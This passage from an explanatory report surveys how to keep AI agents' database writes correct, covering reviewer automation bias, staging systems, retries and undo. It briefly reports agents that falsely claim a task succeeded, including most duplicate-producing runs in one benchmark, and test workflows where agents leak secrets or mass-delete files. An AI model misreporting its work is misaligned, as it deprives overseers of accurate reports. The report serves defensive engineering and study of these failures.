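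*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An agent with an error rate of 1% makes about 100 correct writes for each wrong one, so it will build far more trust than ten correct answers can.

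Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either normal ChatGPT-4o advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with the normal advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The lower average includes the three cases with sound advice, so if the errors affected only the other three, scores in those fell by about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

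Showing the reviewer a source helps but can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

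In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have come from harder questions. Still, if the storeroom screen highlights the "12" on the delivery note beside the agent's mistaken entry of 12, the source appears to confirm the mistake.

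Other kinds of explanation have similar limits. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

The effect can be much smaller when the AI is accurate and the reviewers are specialists. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists saw 5,264 predictions, 120 of them wrong. Only 12 of the wrong predictions (10%) met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, although pathologists may have misjudged some of the other 108 cases even without the AI. The pathologists could also see the evidence, whereas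 someone who approves a stock entry may see only the agent's number.

### AI-assisted cleaning of trial data

An AI tool can help reviewers find errors, but it can also cause them to miss some. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025) tested Octozi, a tool that combines language models with programmed rules to find inconsistencies in clinical trial data. Ten experienced reviewers first worked with spreadsheets. They then had a tutorial, practised with the tool and spent 30 minutes using it on a similar dataset. The patients were synthetic, and the researchers had planted errors in 10% of the data, such as a severity score that didn't match the description of a side effect.

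The share of wrong judgements fell from 54.67% to 8.48%. The counts in the table follow from the paper's totals and percentages.

| Result | Spreadsheets | Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 75 | 224 |
| Errors flagged | 29 | 96 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 12 |
| Correct entries flagged | 36 | 7 |
| Correct entries passed | 5 | 109 |
| Wrong judgements | 54.67% | 8.48% |

Reviewers missed 15% of the errors they judged with spreadsheets and 11% with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which matters to the clinics that have to answer the queries but doesn't show that the tool made reviewers better at recognising errors. With the tool, reviewers checked about three times as many entries in the same time and so found more errors.

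The spreadsheet result also looks odd because reviewers passed only 10 of 75 entries as clean, although 90% of the data contained no planted error. They may have recorded mainly the entries that looked suspicious, in which case the 54.67% leaves out many correct entries that they passed without recording. Octozi puts likely errors at the top of its list, so its 8.48% isn't the error rate of the whole dataset either.

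Everyone used the spreadsheets first, so practice with the task could explain some of the gain. All three authors work for the company that makes Octozi. An independent trial that randomized the order and counted every entry would be more convincing.

Without a reviewer, the tool found 97.5% of the errors in the synthetic dataset, and 77.2% of its flags were correct. Reviewers who used it found 88.9%, and 93.2% of their flags were correct. The reviewers appear to have removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real errors, although the two tests covered different sets of entries.

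### What the reviewer needs to see

A better approval screen would give the storeroom's reviewer several chances to notice the mistake.

| Part of the screen | What it shows for the entry of 12 |
|---|---|
| Whole line of the source | "12 boxes of 10 vials" |
| Old and new values | Stock rises from 30 to 42 vials |
| Related data | The catalogue lists 10 vials per box |
| What happens next | 42 is below the minimum of 60, so the program will order another 120 |

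Putting the old and new values side by side saves the reviewer from searching for the change. People are worse at finding possible faults than at judging them, according to See and colleagues, so the software should do as much of the searching as it can. Showing the old values matters most when an agent overwrites or deletes something, because the request may not otherwise show what will be lost.

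The source passage should include enough context to show the unit. For critical fields, the reviewer could also enter the quantity from the note before seeing the agent's value. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer afterwards. The storeroom's software can prevent this by holding the write whenever the two values differ, instead of letting the reviewer switch to the agent's answer.

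Listing the affected records exposes mistakes that the value alone does not show. An immediate reorder of a drug that was just delivered is strange, so a reviewer who sees one has a reason to open the note. The list should identify the records as well as count them. In an incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. An approval request that showed the job's owner would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake.

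Reviewers also need time for each request, which means sending them fewer. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), which covers seven studies, names speed as one of the main influences on accuracy. But slowing down has limited benefits. When Schoonard and colleagues varied the speed of inspection sixfold, accuracy changed less than twofold. A reviewer who handles one request a minute and stops after two hours can review 120 requests. An agent that makes thousands of writes a day would therefore need a large team of reviewers or a way to select which writes people see.

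The organisation can test whether these measures work by planting errors among the real requests, as it would to test an automated checker. The software must discard the planted errors even if the reviewer approves them. If a reviewer catches 77 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 68% and 84%. At one planted error in every 50 requests, this test would take 5,000 requests, or about 42 days at 120 requests a day. It would also regularly give the reviewer something to find.

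### Approving batches or exceptions

Approving writes in batches reduces the number of requests. A person can check 40 deliveries in one table faster than in 40 separate requests, and can spot patterns, such as one supplier's quantities all being a tenth of their usual size. But one careless click could approve 40 errors. A person could also approve the agent's plan before it starts. Reading a plan to "record the quantity printed on each note" might reveal the confusion between boxes and vials before it affects any records, and Claude Code's users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. None of these studies tests batch approval of database changes, so an organisation would have to plant errors in its own batches to learn how well people review them.

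The other option is to let automated checks pass most writes and send only the exceptions to a person. In the earlier example of 10,000 writes, the check flagged 278 for review, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If the reviewer catches 77% of those 80 errors, the same rate as the chip inspectors, the two steps stop about 62 of the 100.

A reviewer who examined all 10,000 writes would have to catch more than 62% of the errors to do better than one who examined only the exceptions. The chip inspectors did so when faults were common, but Anthropic's testers fell far below that rate when dangerous commands were rare. Reviewing exceptions therefore looks like the better choice for large numbers of routine writes, as long as the automated check is reasonably good. The reviewer never sees the 20 errors that the check passes, so someone should also compare a random sample of the passed writes with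 their sources.

The main objection is that people who see only exceptions lose practice at the work. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that calls this a gradual, long-term risk for physicians who rely on decision support, but gives no measurement of lost skill. Still, experience seems to protect reviewers. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and the more experienced of Octozi's ten reviewers gained more from the tool.

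An organisation that hands all its routine entries to an agent may eventually have no reviewers with experience of making those entries. Storeroom staff could keep some of that experience by entering a few deliveries each week without seeing the agent's entries. Comparing the two sets would also give the storeroom a small, regular sample of the agent's errors.

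## Holding writes back, confirming them and undoing them

A reviewer can stop the entry of 12 vials only if the software hasn't yet committed it. But the agent's task may include other writes, such as marking the purchase order as complete and emailing the supplier that 108 vials are missing. If the email goes out before the reviewer rejects the stock entry, the storeroom staff have to explain a complaint about vials they already have.

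### What a database transaction covers

A database transaction groups several writes so that either all take effect or none do. The storeroom could put the stock entry and the order's new status in one transaction. If the second write fails, the database discards the first too, which programmers call a rollback. Other users never see the new stock beside an order that is still marked outstanding.

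An agent's whole task rarely fits into one database transaction. The agent may take minutes to read documents and decide what to do, and a pharmacist couldn't record a withdrawal if the database locked the stock record for that long. The orders may be in a separate system that can't join the transaction, and a database can't roll back an email that has already been sent.

Many tools also commit each request separately. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents change an SQLite database. The tool committed each update before returning a result, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel.

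### Cordon: holding back the whole task

Cordon, Chen and colleagues' system, extends the idea of a transaction to everything an agent does in one task. It sits between the agent and its tools. Local changes go into a private copy of the data, which the agent can read but other users can't. Emails, orders and other external actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used for each change.

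Cordon then checks the task as a whole, and commits it only if three conditions hold:

commit ⇒ valid **and** external effects still held **and** local changes recoverable

A task is valid if it fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. External effects are still held if the outbox hasn't released anything. Local changes are recoverable if the software can restore every changed or deleted item.

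| Stage | Stock record | Email to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works on the task | Private copy shows 42 vials; everyone else sees 30 | Waits in the outbox |
| Check fails | Software discards the private copy | Software cancels the email |
| Check succeeds | Everyone sees 42 | Software sends the email and logs it |

Before it commits, Cordon saves a list of the planned changes so it can finish or reverse them after a crash. If the crash interrupted the agent's commands, a person has to review the task. Cordon doesn't resend an external action unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

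Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which the agent would leak a secret, change a sensitive file or delete many files at once. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers had built the workflows around the kinds of risk its rules cover.

None of the workflows contained a plausible but wrong value. The entry of 12 vials could meet all three conditions, because the user asked for the delivery to be recorded and the agent has permission to record it. Staging leaves time to compare the entry with the delivery note, but someone still has to add that comparison to the check.

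The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds, or 23% longer, when a reviewer approved every risky step. When the reviewer rejected risky steps, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because tasks ended early. On small sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one test, and 100% both ways on another.

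Cancelling staged work was fast and thorough. In 15 trials, Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue each time. Restoring files with Git, a common version-control program, took 11 milliseconds but typically left 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

Cordon can't cover changes that bypass it or tools whose effects it can't detect. Staging also fails when the agent needs an outside response before it can continue. If the agent has to order replacement vials and record the supplier's confirmation number, the order can't wait in an outbox until the end of the task. The storeroom would have to split the task and check the first part before sending the order.

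### Committing one step at a time

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use a smaller unit: a single step in which the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If the result passes, the software adds it to a workspace where later steps can't overwrite it. If it fails, the software discards the changes and removes the attempt from the agent's working memory, so that the failure doesn't mislead the agent in later steps. The agent can retry each step twice.

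Sun and colleagues adapt the four database properties known as ACID. Atomicity means all of a transaction's effects happen or none do, and consistency means the result obeys the database's rules. Isolation keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other, and durability means committed data survive a crash. An agent may take a different route each time it does a task, so Sun and colleagues apply these requirements to what it commits rather than the steps it takes. Where an effect can't be rolled back, they call for an action that compensates for it.

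They tested the design on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, against Claude Code running the same models.

| Model | Claude Code score | Transactional agent score | Code steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0 | 74.6 | 9.4 → 22.8 | $0.08 → $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 8.8 → 22.5 | $0.12 → $0.61 |

In one subject area, the agent scored 90.0 with its failed attempts hidden and 78.3 when they stayed in its files and memory. This is evidence for discarding failed work completely, although the tasks involved analysing files, not updating a database that other people were using.

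The validation step might not catch the storeroom's error either. A small model estimates how much the evidence raises the likelihood of the agent's decision, and the software triggers a retry if the increase is small. The delivery note contains the number 12, so it would probably raise the likelihood of the wrong entry.

### When the outcome of a write is unknown

Once the software releases a write, the result may be unclear. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four failures in which a tool's response does not reliably show the state of the data.

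| Failure | Storeroom example | Result of an immediate retry |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The database adds 120 vials, but the confirmation never arrives | The database adds 240 vials in total |
| Delayed visibility | The agent reads a copy of the database that doesn't yet show the entry | A second entry |
| Partial success | The database stores three of a note's five lines | Duplicates of the three stored lines |
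| Stale conflict | Another user changes the record first, so the write fails | The agent repeats a decision based on old data |

Their remedy is to read the record back before retrying. After an unclear response, the software checks whether the write is complete, absent or still uncertain. It stops if the write is complete, resends it if it is absent, and waits and checks again if the result is uncertain. The check has to cover every required field, because a program that only checks that the record exists would accept a partial write.

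Reading back also catches cases where the agent falsely reports success, since the software checks the data instead of the agent's report. But like the database's own success message, this check shows only that the database stored 12, which could still be the wrong value.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the remedy in 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent duplicated an action.

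| Frequency of faults | Customer, immediate retry | Customer, read-back first | Invoice, immediate retry | Invoice, read-back first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison makes the remedy look more effective than it is because the researchers told the other agents to retry without checking. Each percentage is also based on only 25 runs. In a separate test of the customer task, agents that read back and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and duplicated an action in 20%. Agents that read back and then retried if necessary succeeded in 72% and duplicated an action in 28%. The difference may be due to chance, but every retry creates another opportunity for a duplicate.

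### Late requests and request keys

Reading a record back before retrying a write fails if the first request is still in transit. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured this in LIMBO, a set of simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, across 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When a write had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request took effect 90 seconds late, they duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered a request twice, writes were duplicated in 74% of runs, because no error message prompted the agent to check.

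A better model can't fully solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a request times out and the agent finds no new record. The request may have failed, or it may take effect in ten minutes. Until then, the agent can't tell which by reading the database. If it resends failed requests during those ten minutes, it will also resend slow ones, and the database will store the slow ones twice.

Waiting helps if the organisation knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking performed every action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour did so in only 84% of runs, which took an average of 50 minutes.

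A request key, or idempotency key, works better. The software attaches the same key each time it sends a particular write. The receiving service carries out the first request with that key and answers any repeat with the original result, so if a slow request and its retry both arrive, only one takes effect. In LIMBO, allowing keys on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

Li found no duplicates among 432 retries that reused the original key. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The software, rather than the model, should therefore create and keep the key. The storeroom could build the key from the same details that its rule against duplicate entries uses. A key based only on the drug and quantity would block a second, genuine delivery of 120 vials.

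The software also has to keep its keys when it restores an agent to an earlier point in its task. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that repeats a payment after being restored but generates a new reference number for it, so the bank treats it as a new payment. The paper's survey of 12 major agent frameworks found none that ensured each tool action happened exactly once.

LIMBO also exposed weaknesses in two common safeguards, automatic retries and read-backs. When software repeated failed requests without telling the agent, the share of runs with no missing or duplicate action fell from 72% to 50%. Agents made more duplicates when they could read a write back (28–31%) than when they couldn't (13%), because agents without a read-back usually asked a human operator. A read-back that misses late requests can falsely reassure the agent. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported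 that it had completed the task.

### Advice after a failure

Success on normal tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent recovers from faults. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when the tools worked but only 39.0% when the researchers introduced faults. Telling the agent what to do after a fault doesn't reliably help.

In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested such advice in a working copy of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Agents had to read some files, create one issue and write one report while Gupta introduced rate limits, server errors and other faults. If an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with instructions or a neutral reminder that it could continue.

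Compared with the reminder, the advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points. It made no difference for GPT-4.1 mini and raised GPT-4.1's rate by 1.1 points, but both results are uncertain because some runs are missing. In the 20 cases where GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the reminder, it had hit a temporary rate limit. The advice was to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, and the model stopped without using another tool. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, also did worse with advice in 17 of 215 comparisons and better in none.

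A revised version worked better for GPT-4o mini, which left the data correct in 161 of 192 runs, compared to 142 under the neutral reminder. This version also gave the agent information from the software's own log, so the advice may not explain the gain. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly all the recoverable tasks either way, which left little room for improvement.

LIMBO reports a similar problem with a safeguard that told GPT-6 Sol the software would check before repeating any request. The model then asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate for late requests rose from 50% to 71%. It is probably safer to give an agent facts, such as "this request may still be in progress", and let the software decide whether to resend the request.

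### Restoring a value without losing later work

If nobody catches the error before the commit, someone has to repair the record. Suppose the agent adds 12 vials instead of 120 to a balance of 30 on Monday morning, and a pharmacist takes 10 vials that afternoon. The record then shows 32, but the shelf holds 140. Restoring the saved balance of 30 and adding 120 gives 150, which is 10 too many because restoring the balance also erases the pharmacist's withdrawal.

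Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, someone else changed another paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

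A compensating entry avoids the problem in the storeroom by leaving the old entries in place and adding a new one that corrects their total.

| Time | Entry | Change | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Agent records delivery | +12 | 42 |
| Monday, 14:00 | Pharmacist takes vials | −10 | 32 |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Storekeeper corrects delivery: agent entered boxes as vials | +108 | 140 |

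The balance is now correct, but on Monday night the reordering program read a balance of 32 vials and ordered another 120. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action completely. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the person or agent making the repair must have permission to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. The storeroom meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the supplier received the order.

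The storeroom may still be able to cancel the order, perhaps for a fee. If the supplier has already shipped the vials, the storeroom can return them or use them before they expire. But if a doctor decided to give a patient another drug on Monday because the database showed a shortage, the storeroom can't reverse that decision. Vanlightly gives the simpler example of an email, which a recipient can't unread.

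Organisations can decide in advance which actions they could reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions by whether another action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. The sorting takes judgement. When a reviewer rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the ratings matched those Waghmare and Sufi had drafted. A tool's name isn't enough to classify it, because the same order may be easy to cancel with one supplier and impossible with another.

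### MemTX: repairing what depends on an error

The software can find the other records that used the wrong balance only if it tracks lineage, meaning which values came from which. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tracks lineage in memory shared by several agents. Each record has a source, a confidence level, a period of validity and links to the records it came from.

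In MemTX's main example, a support agent looks up order 841 and records that the customer is eligible for a refund. The record starts as tentative, and the software blocks the refund while it remains so. Before committing the record, MemTX checks whether the evidence is strong enough, whether the record is still valid, whether it conflicts with another record and whether anyone has withdrawn a record it depends on.

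If someone later finds that the lookup was wrong, MemTX follows the links from the bad record to everything that depends on it. Its next step depends on the type of record.

| What depends on the wrong record | What MemTX does | Storeroom equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Another belief | Withdraws it | A note that the drug is running out |
| A summary, profile or copy | Sets it aside until someone rebuilds it | The month-end valuation |
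| A reversible action | Logs that someone needs to compensate for it | An order the supplier can still cancel |
| An irreversible action | Logs it as "leaked" | A warning that doctors have already read |

The researchers compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 where the agent should have been able to proceed. MemTX had the highest success rate with four of the five models, succeeding in 81% to 96% of cases. With GPT-5.5, it scored 76% and the best alternative scored 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test with two models, removing the repair of dependent records lowered MemTX's success rate by about 11 percentage points.

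In another test, with 24 refund decisions, MemTX was the only method that never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The other methods led to such actions in 13% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than the alternative that used the most. The researchers built these tests to target the failures that MemTX addresses, so the results don't show how often it would help in ordinary work.

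MemTX can follow only the links that exist. In one group of tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed every case, whether it used MemTX or another method. GPT-5.5 copied the information without naming its source, so MemTX had no link to follow. An agent in the storeroom could cause the same problem by writing "stock is low" in a planning file without citing the balance.

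Software can create many of these links without the agent's help. Cordon gives each tool result an identifier and records when a later action uses it. A cruder method treats every write as dependent on everything the agent read earlier in the task. This would miss fewer dependent records but flag many harmless ones. Neither method can track a number that someone reads on a screen and repeats over the phone.

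### Why a correction keeps the old value

Under the University of Arizona guidance, trial staff must leave a wrong value legible and may not backdate a correction, alter the original time or destroy the original document. They must tell the investigator if a correction could affect safety data or a main result of the trial.

Besides preventing fraud, keeping the old value helps people trace the effects of an error. If the storekeeper changed the 12 to 120 and left no trace, Monday's balance would appear to have been 140 all along. Nobody could explain why the program had ordered more vials, or work out which other decisions to review. The old value and the two dates show that anyone who used the balance between Monday at 09:00 and Tuesday at 10:00 may have relied on the error.

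A database can follow the rule by storing corrections as new entries, as in the table of Monday's and Tuesday's changes. Programs that need only the current balance can add up the entries, while anyone investigating can see what the balance was at any time. Some records will still need special treatment, for example if a privacy law requires an organisation to delete personal data.

### What an audit trail of agent writes must hold

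A log of an agent's writes needs to record more than a trial's audit trail does, because the reason for a change may involve a model, a prompt, several documents and an automatic retry.

| What to record | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|
| Record, field, old value, new value and time | How long the balance was wrong |
| Agent, model version, instructions and the person who gave it authority | Which other writes may have the same cause |
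| Source document and passage | What the value should have been |
| Request key, every attempt and its outcome, including "unknown" | Whether the agent entered the delivery twice |
| Checks and approvals, with what the reviewer saw | Why nobody stopped the write |
| Programs and agents that used the value in later writes | Which other records need repair |
| External actions and whether the software sent them | Whom to contact |
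| Any correction, with its author, date and reason | Whether the repair is complete |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. Someone who finds a bad record then knows which orders, payments and messages to deal with. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an agent's changes.

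Logging every read could produce more data than the storeroom's database holds. A reasonable compromise is to log only reads by programs and agents that go on to write something or act outside the system. This would include the reordering program but not a pharmacist who glances at the balance, so a serious error might still require a message to everyone who could have seen it.

The software should write the log, since the agent may not detect its own duplicate or failed changes. Vanlightly recommends logging each operation before it takes effect, which leaves evidence even if the system crashes halfway. He also doubts that an agent should repair its own mistakes, because the misunderstanding that caused the error can also make the repair wrong. If the storeroom's agent still treats 12 boxes as 12 vials, it could change the storekeeper's 140 back to 32.

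## Which checks are worth their cost

A check has to save more than it costs, including the time staff spend on its false alarms. If the storeroom put every delivery through every check described so far, from format rules to a reviewer holding the delivery note, it would probably spend more on checking than it loses to wrong entries.

### The cost test

Without checks, each write costs an average of *p* × *L*, where *p* is the agent's error rate and *L* is the loss from an uncaught wrong value. A check that catches a share *s* of errors prevents that loss in a share *p* × *s* of all writes. Correcting each caught error costs *r*, so the check saves *p* × *s* × (*L* − *r*) per write.

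The storeroom pays *c* each time it runs the check. It also pays *h* for each false alarm, and a share (1 − *p*) × *f* of all writes sets one off, where *f* is the false alarm rate. The check pays when

*p* × *s* × (*L* − *r*) > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*

The loss *L* should include the wrong stock count and all the damage that follows from it, such as the unnecessary order and the wrong valuation.

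Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar test for deciding when a person should review a value that software has read from a document. Review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the value is wrong by more than *c*/*L*. Unlike the formula above, this test accounts for reviewers who change correct values to wrong ones. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on how often reviewers do this.

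### The storeroom's sums

The figures in this example are invented. The agent records 2% of deliveries incorrectly, and an uncaught error costs an average of €40. The storeroom could add an AI source check, in which a second model compares each entry with the delivery note.

| Symbol | Meaning | AI source check |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Error rate before the check | 2% |
| *s* | Catch rate | 70% |
| *f* | False alarm rate | 3% |
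| *L* | Loss from an uncaught error | €40 |
| *r* | Cost of correcting a caught error | €1 |
| *c* | Cost of running the check once | €0.01 |
| *h* | Cost of a false alarm | €2 |

The check saves the storeroom 0.02 × 0.7 × €39, or about €0.55 per write. It costs about €0.07 per write, with €0.01 for running it and about €0.06 for false alarms, so a model that was free to run would hardly change the result.

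The AI check leaves errors in about 0.6% of writes. Suppose a person then compares each remaining entry with the note, at a cost of €1.50 per entry, and catches 80% of those errors with no false alarms. If each caught error saves €39, this second check saves about €0.19 per entry (0.006 × 0.8 × €39), which is less than it costs. If the delivery is a controlled drug and an uncaught error costs €5,000, the same check saves about €24 per entry.

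| Check | Loss from an uncaught error | Saving per write | Cost per write |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI source check | €40 | €0.55 | €0.07 |
| Person, after the AI check | €40 | €0.19 | €1.50 |
| Person, after the AI check | €5,000 | €24 | €1.50 |

Lonkar's concern about reviewers' own mistakes matters for the controlled drug. If the reviewer wrongly changes one correct entry in 1,000 and nobody notices, the storeroom loses about €5 per write on average, a fifth of what the review saves.

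An organisation rarely knows exactly what an error costs, but it can still use the test by working out how large the loss must be for a check to be worth its cost. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does this for the software that runs a model as an agent. It calculates how much a falsely approved task must cost to justify a more expensive set-up. In the storeroom, the AI check is worth its cost if an uncaught error costs more than about €6. The person's review is worth its cost above €95 if it is the only check, and above €314 if it follows the AI check. A manager may not know whether a wrong controlled drug count costs €2,000 or €10,000, but either figure is high enough to justify adding the person's review to the AI check.

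The test also leaves out the cost of setting up a check. If the AI check costs €5,000 to build and test, its net gain of €0.48 per write would repay that after about 10,500 deliveries, or seven months at 50 deliveries a day. A programmed rule can be worth its cost even if it catches only 5% of errors. It would then save €0.04 per write, which is more than it costs as long as it flags fewer than 2% of correct writes.

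### When the person misses the same errors

The €24 figure depends on the person catching 80% of the errors that the AI check missed. But those are likely to be the harder errors, caused by things that agents, models and people can all misread, such as a smudged digit or a unit printed only at the top of the page.

In 10,000 writes, the agent makes 200 errors, of which the AI check catches 140 and misses 60. A person who reviewed all 200 errors and caught 80% would miss 40. If the AI check also missed all 40 of those, the person would catch 20 of the remaining 60, or a third. The review would then save about €10 per controlled drug delivery instead of €24, and it would pay for itself only when an error costs more than about €750.

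The overlap can be worse if people don't read carefully. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that the automatic classifier had let through. At that catch rate, reviewing a controlled drug entry would save about €1.55, barely more than the €1.50 it costs. The storeroom therefore needs to measure the reviewer's catch rate on errors that have passed the AI check. It can do this by planting errors in old deliveries, running the AI check and giving the reviewer only the deliveries that pass.

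How much a check saves depends on which checks run before it. The AI check saves €0.55 per write if it runs first, but would save only €0.11 after a person has caught 80% of the errors. It makes sense to run the cheapest check first, then consider whether each further check would save more than it costs on the errors that remain.

### Deming's rule: inspect all or nothing

Factories faced the same choice long before AI agents. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (1989), the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a rule for inspecting parts as they arrive from a supplier. The rule compares the share of defective parts, *p*, with the ratio *k*₁/*k*₂, where *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ is the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that fails because of a defective part.

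- If *p* is less than *k*₁/*k*₂, inspect nothing.
- If *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, inspect everything.

This is the cost test for a perfect check, because the test becomes *p* > *c*/(*L* − *r*) when *s* is 100% and there are no false alarms. Every part is equally likely to be defective, so if inspecting one part is worth the cost, inspecting all of them is too, and inspecting only half never gives the lowest cost.

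In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer inspected every incoming circuit for 30 cents. Replacing a bad one later cost 100 times as much, so inspection would save money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only about 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits.

Another example, closer to data entry, is a bank that could check a transaction for 25 cents, while correcting an error later cost an average of $500. With one error per 1,000 transactions, twice the break-even rate, the rule favours checking everything. But Deming adds that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best. If the checker finds half, checking saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 per transaction, which equals the 25 cents it costs. Deming recommends having two people do critical calculations separately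 and a machine compare the results, which is a form of double entry.

### Where the rule breaks down for agents

Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, that a defective part always makes the product fail, and that replacement parts are available. A wrong stock entry may never get a final test. The first sign could be an empty shelf, so the later cost is harder to estimate than the cost of a repair on a production line. Deming warns that when a defect reaches a customer, the loss of business can be enormous and impossible to estimate.

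The rule also requires a stable process. In 1985, the inspection specialist Papadakis called two assumptions critical, that the factory monitors the process continuously and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. In several of the manufacturing cases he examined, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. An agent can suddenly become unstable if its supplier updates the model or a wholesaler redesigns its delivery note.

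Deming gives Joyce Orsini's rules for parts of unpredictable quality. The factory inspects every part if *k*₂ is at least 1,000 times *k*₁, and none if it is less than 10 times. In between, it tests 200 parts from each batch, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and inspects the whole batch if it finds a defect. By these rules, a person in the storeroom would check every controlled drug entry, because the ratio of *k*₂ to *k*₁ is over 3,000. For ordinary drugs the ratio is 26, so the person would check a sample of 200.

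Sampling is especially useful for agents because their errors cluster. Deming's all-or-nothing rule works when one part gives no information about the next. But suppose the agent's 2% error rate comes entirely from misreading every delivery note from one of 50 suppliers. Having a person check every delivery would cost €1.50 per entry and save €0.62. Checking one delivery from each supplier would cost €75 and have an 80% chance of exposing the problem. If that supplier makes 200 deliveries a year, finding the problem early could prevent almost €8,000 in losses.

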